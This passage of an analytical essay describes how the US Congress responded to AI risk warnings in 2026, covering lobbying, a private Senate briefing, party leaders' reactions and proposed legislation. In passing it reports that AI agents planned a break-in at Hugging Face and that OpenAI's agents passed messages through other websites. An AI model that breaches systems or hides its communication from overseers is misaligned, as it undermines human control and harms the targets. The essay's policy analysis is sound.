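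In the meantime, companies do much of the explaining to legislators. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These figures show how much the companies will pay for access, but not how many views they change. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let a court suspend a dangerous model. Fellowships such as TechCongress place technical experts in members' offices, but critics say some of these programmes have ties to the industry.

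In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, a working paper on congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021, Dye finds that academics make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is unfamiliar. As the issue becomes established, think tanks and government agencies take a larger share. Dye attributes this to the fact that academics can study a problem before any politician cares about it. If AI follows this pattern, the next few years will be researchers' best chance to shape how Congress understands its dangers.

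Legislators could also learn from using advanced AI themselves, but many can't do so at work. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools that the debate is about. A senator who has only seen a chatbot write a press release may find it hard to imagine 1,200 agents planning a break-in.

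### September 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face was already worrying some members. Then, in the second week of September, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other websites to pass messages, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave up his shares in Anthropic, and several people who still worked there publicly agreed with him (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down, and within hours Sam Altman and Elon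 Musk said they agreed.

The members were all responding to the same few days of news, but Solender and The Straits Times report very different requests.

| Member | Request | Danger it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) | A way to switch off any AI system | Loss of control |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Superintelligence |
| Chuck Schumer (Democrat) | A classified briefing on model testing, China's access to chips and AI-aided cyberattacks | Mostly misuse and competition with China |
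| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A select committee on AI with members from both parties | None in particular |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress | None in particular |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Careful policymaking that lets AI flourish | None in particular |

Moran's caution is notable because he had introduced the shutdown bill with Lieu. They agreed on a remedy even though one was talking about the apocalypse and the other about helping AI to flourish.

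The warnings also put some people off. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same Democrat supported a select committee because its members could learn about AI so that everyone else's staff wouldn't have to. Fong describes members of Congress relying on colleagues in roughly this way when they don't know a subject. Many people who had never studied the danger could therefore adopt the select committee's view of it.

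### The private briefing

Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September about what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The planned speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the breach for METR. Nobody from the large AI companies was due to speak.

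Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* reports that he called the breach a "little Chernobyl" and said AI was now designing better AI, which would get out of control unless people slowed it down. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reports that Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members.

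The people in the room probably heard a fairly consistent account of one danger. But only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, took part, according to HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, citing NBC News. If Zelizer and Fong are right that legislators learn from colleagues they already trust, one senator is a limited way to reach a party of about 50. Because this was a briefing rather than a hearing, nobody kept a record that absent members could read later.

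### How the leaders responded

Hakeem Jeffries, who led the Democrats in the House, said in an interview that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). President Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, had already rejected emergency action.

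Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the chance to pass anything before the midterm elections had almost gone. Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that by the next day 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House went into recess anyway. When technology executives visited the White House at the end of the month, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

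McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that members had become more willing to regulate AI but that a law might still take a long time. Part of the delay is due to the calendar, since the House had only four working days left before the election. It is less clear whether any members had changed their minds. Nobody had surveyed them in August, so those who voiced concern in September may have been newly persuaded, or may have worried for years and only then had a reason to say so. Some may have wanted voters to see them respond.

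### What lasted until December

AI remained a political issue after the alarm faded. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI and data centres, so the result doesn't distinguish fear of extinction from concern about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres.

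Electricity bills probably mattered more. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, the cost of electricity and children's use of chatbots. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for people whose electricity costs rise because of data centres. This fits Schiff's finding that Congress follows the public on economic questions, though senators had introduced the bill in September, before the election.

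Democrats named still more dangers when they described their plans for 2027. In *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026), Sanders lists jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy before superintelligence, and Representative Yvette Clarke wants rules on how AI companies use personal data. Trump could veto any bill that comes out of these plans.

The clearest agreement between the parties in November was about China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's links to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal did more to win that support than Coxon or Hinton did. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) had collected a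 varied set of promised investigations by 1 December, and the latest concerned Nvidia, Google's dealings with schools, and government surveillance.

September therefore seems to have produced a shared sense of urgency, mostly among Democrats, but much less agreement about what to fear. The exception is recursive self-improvement, a specific route to disaster that Hinton and Amodei had both warned about and that several proposals have since addressed. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to make developers disclose such work and submit it to audits. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna and a newly elected senator, Abdul El-Sayed, want to restrict or ban it.

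They may have lost a Republican ally over it. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not accepted her changes by December, and she was prepared to go ahead without him. The changes would also have let states keep stricter laws, so he may not have been objecting to the part about self-improvement. He was hoping to get an AI bill from the summer passed before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year until 2029. Graves estimates that a new technology office would cost about the same, but the center is part of the Commerce Department and answers to the president, not to Congress.

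Jeffries had not decided on the plan for a select committee by December, and some Democrats who expected to lead existing committees were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader after a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI. More than 50 outside groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give the important committees only to members who refuse money from the technology industry's political action committees, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

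In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a smaller body, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Moran and the Democrats Don Beyer and George Whitesides. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out the cause, and tell the rest of Congress. A caucus can't demand documents, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to share. But its members would be looking at the same incident together, and Republicans would hear the result from Moran as well as from Democrats.
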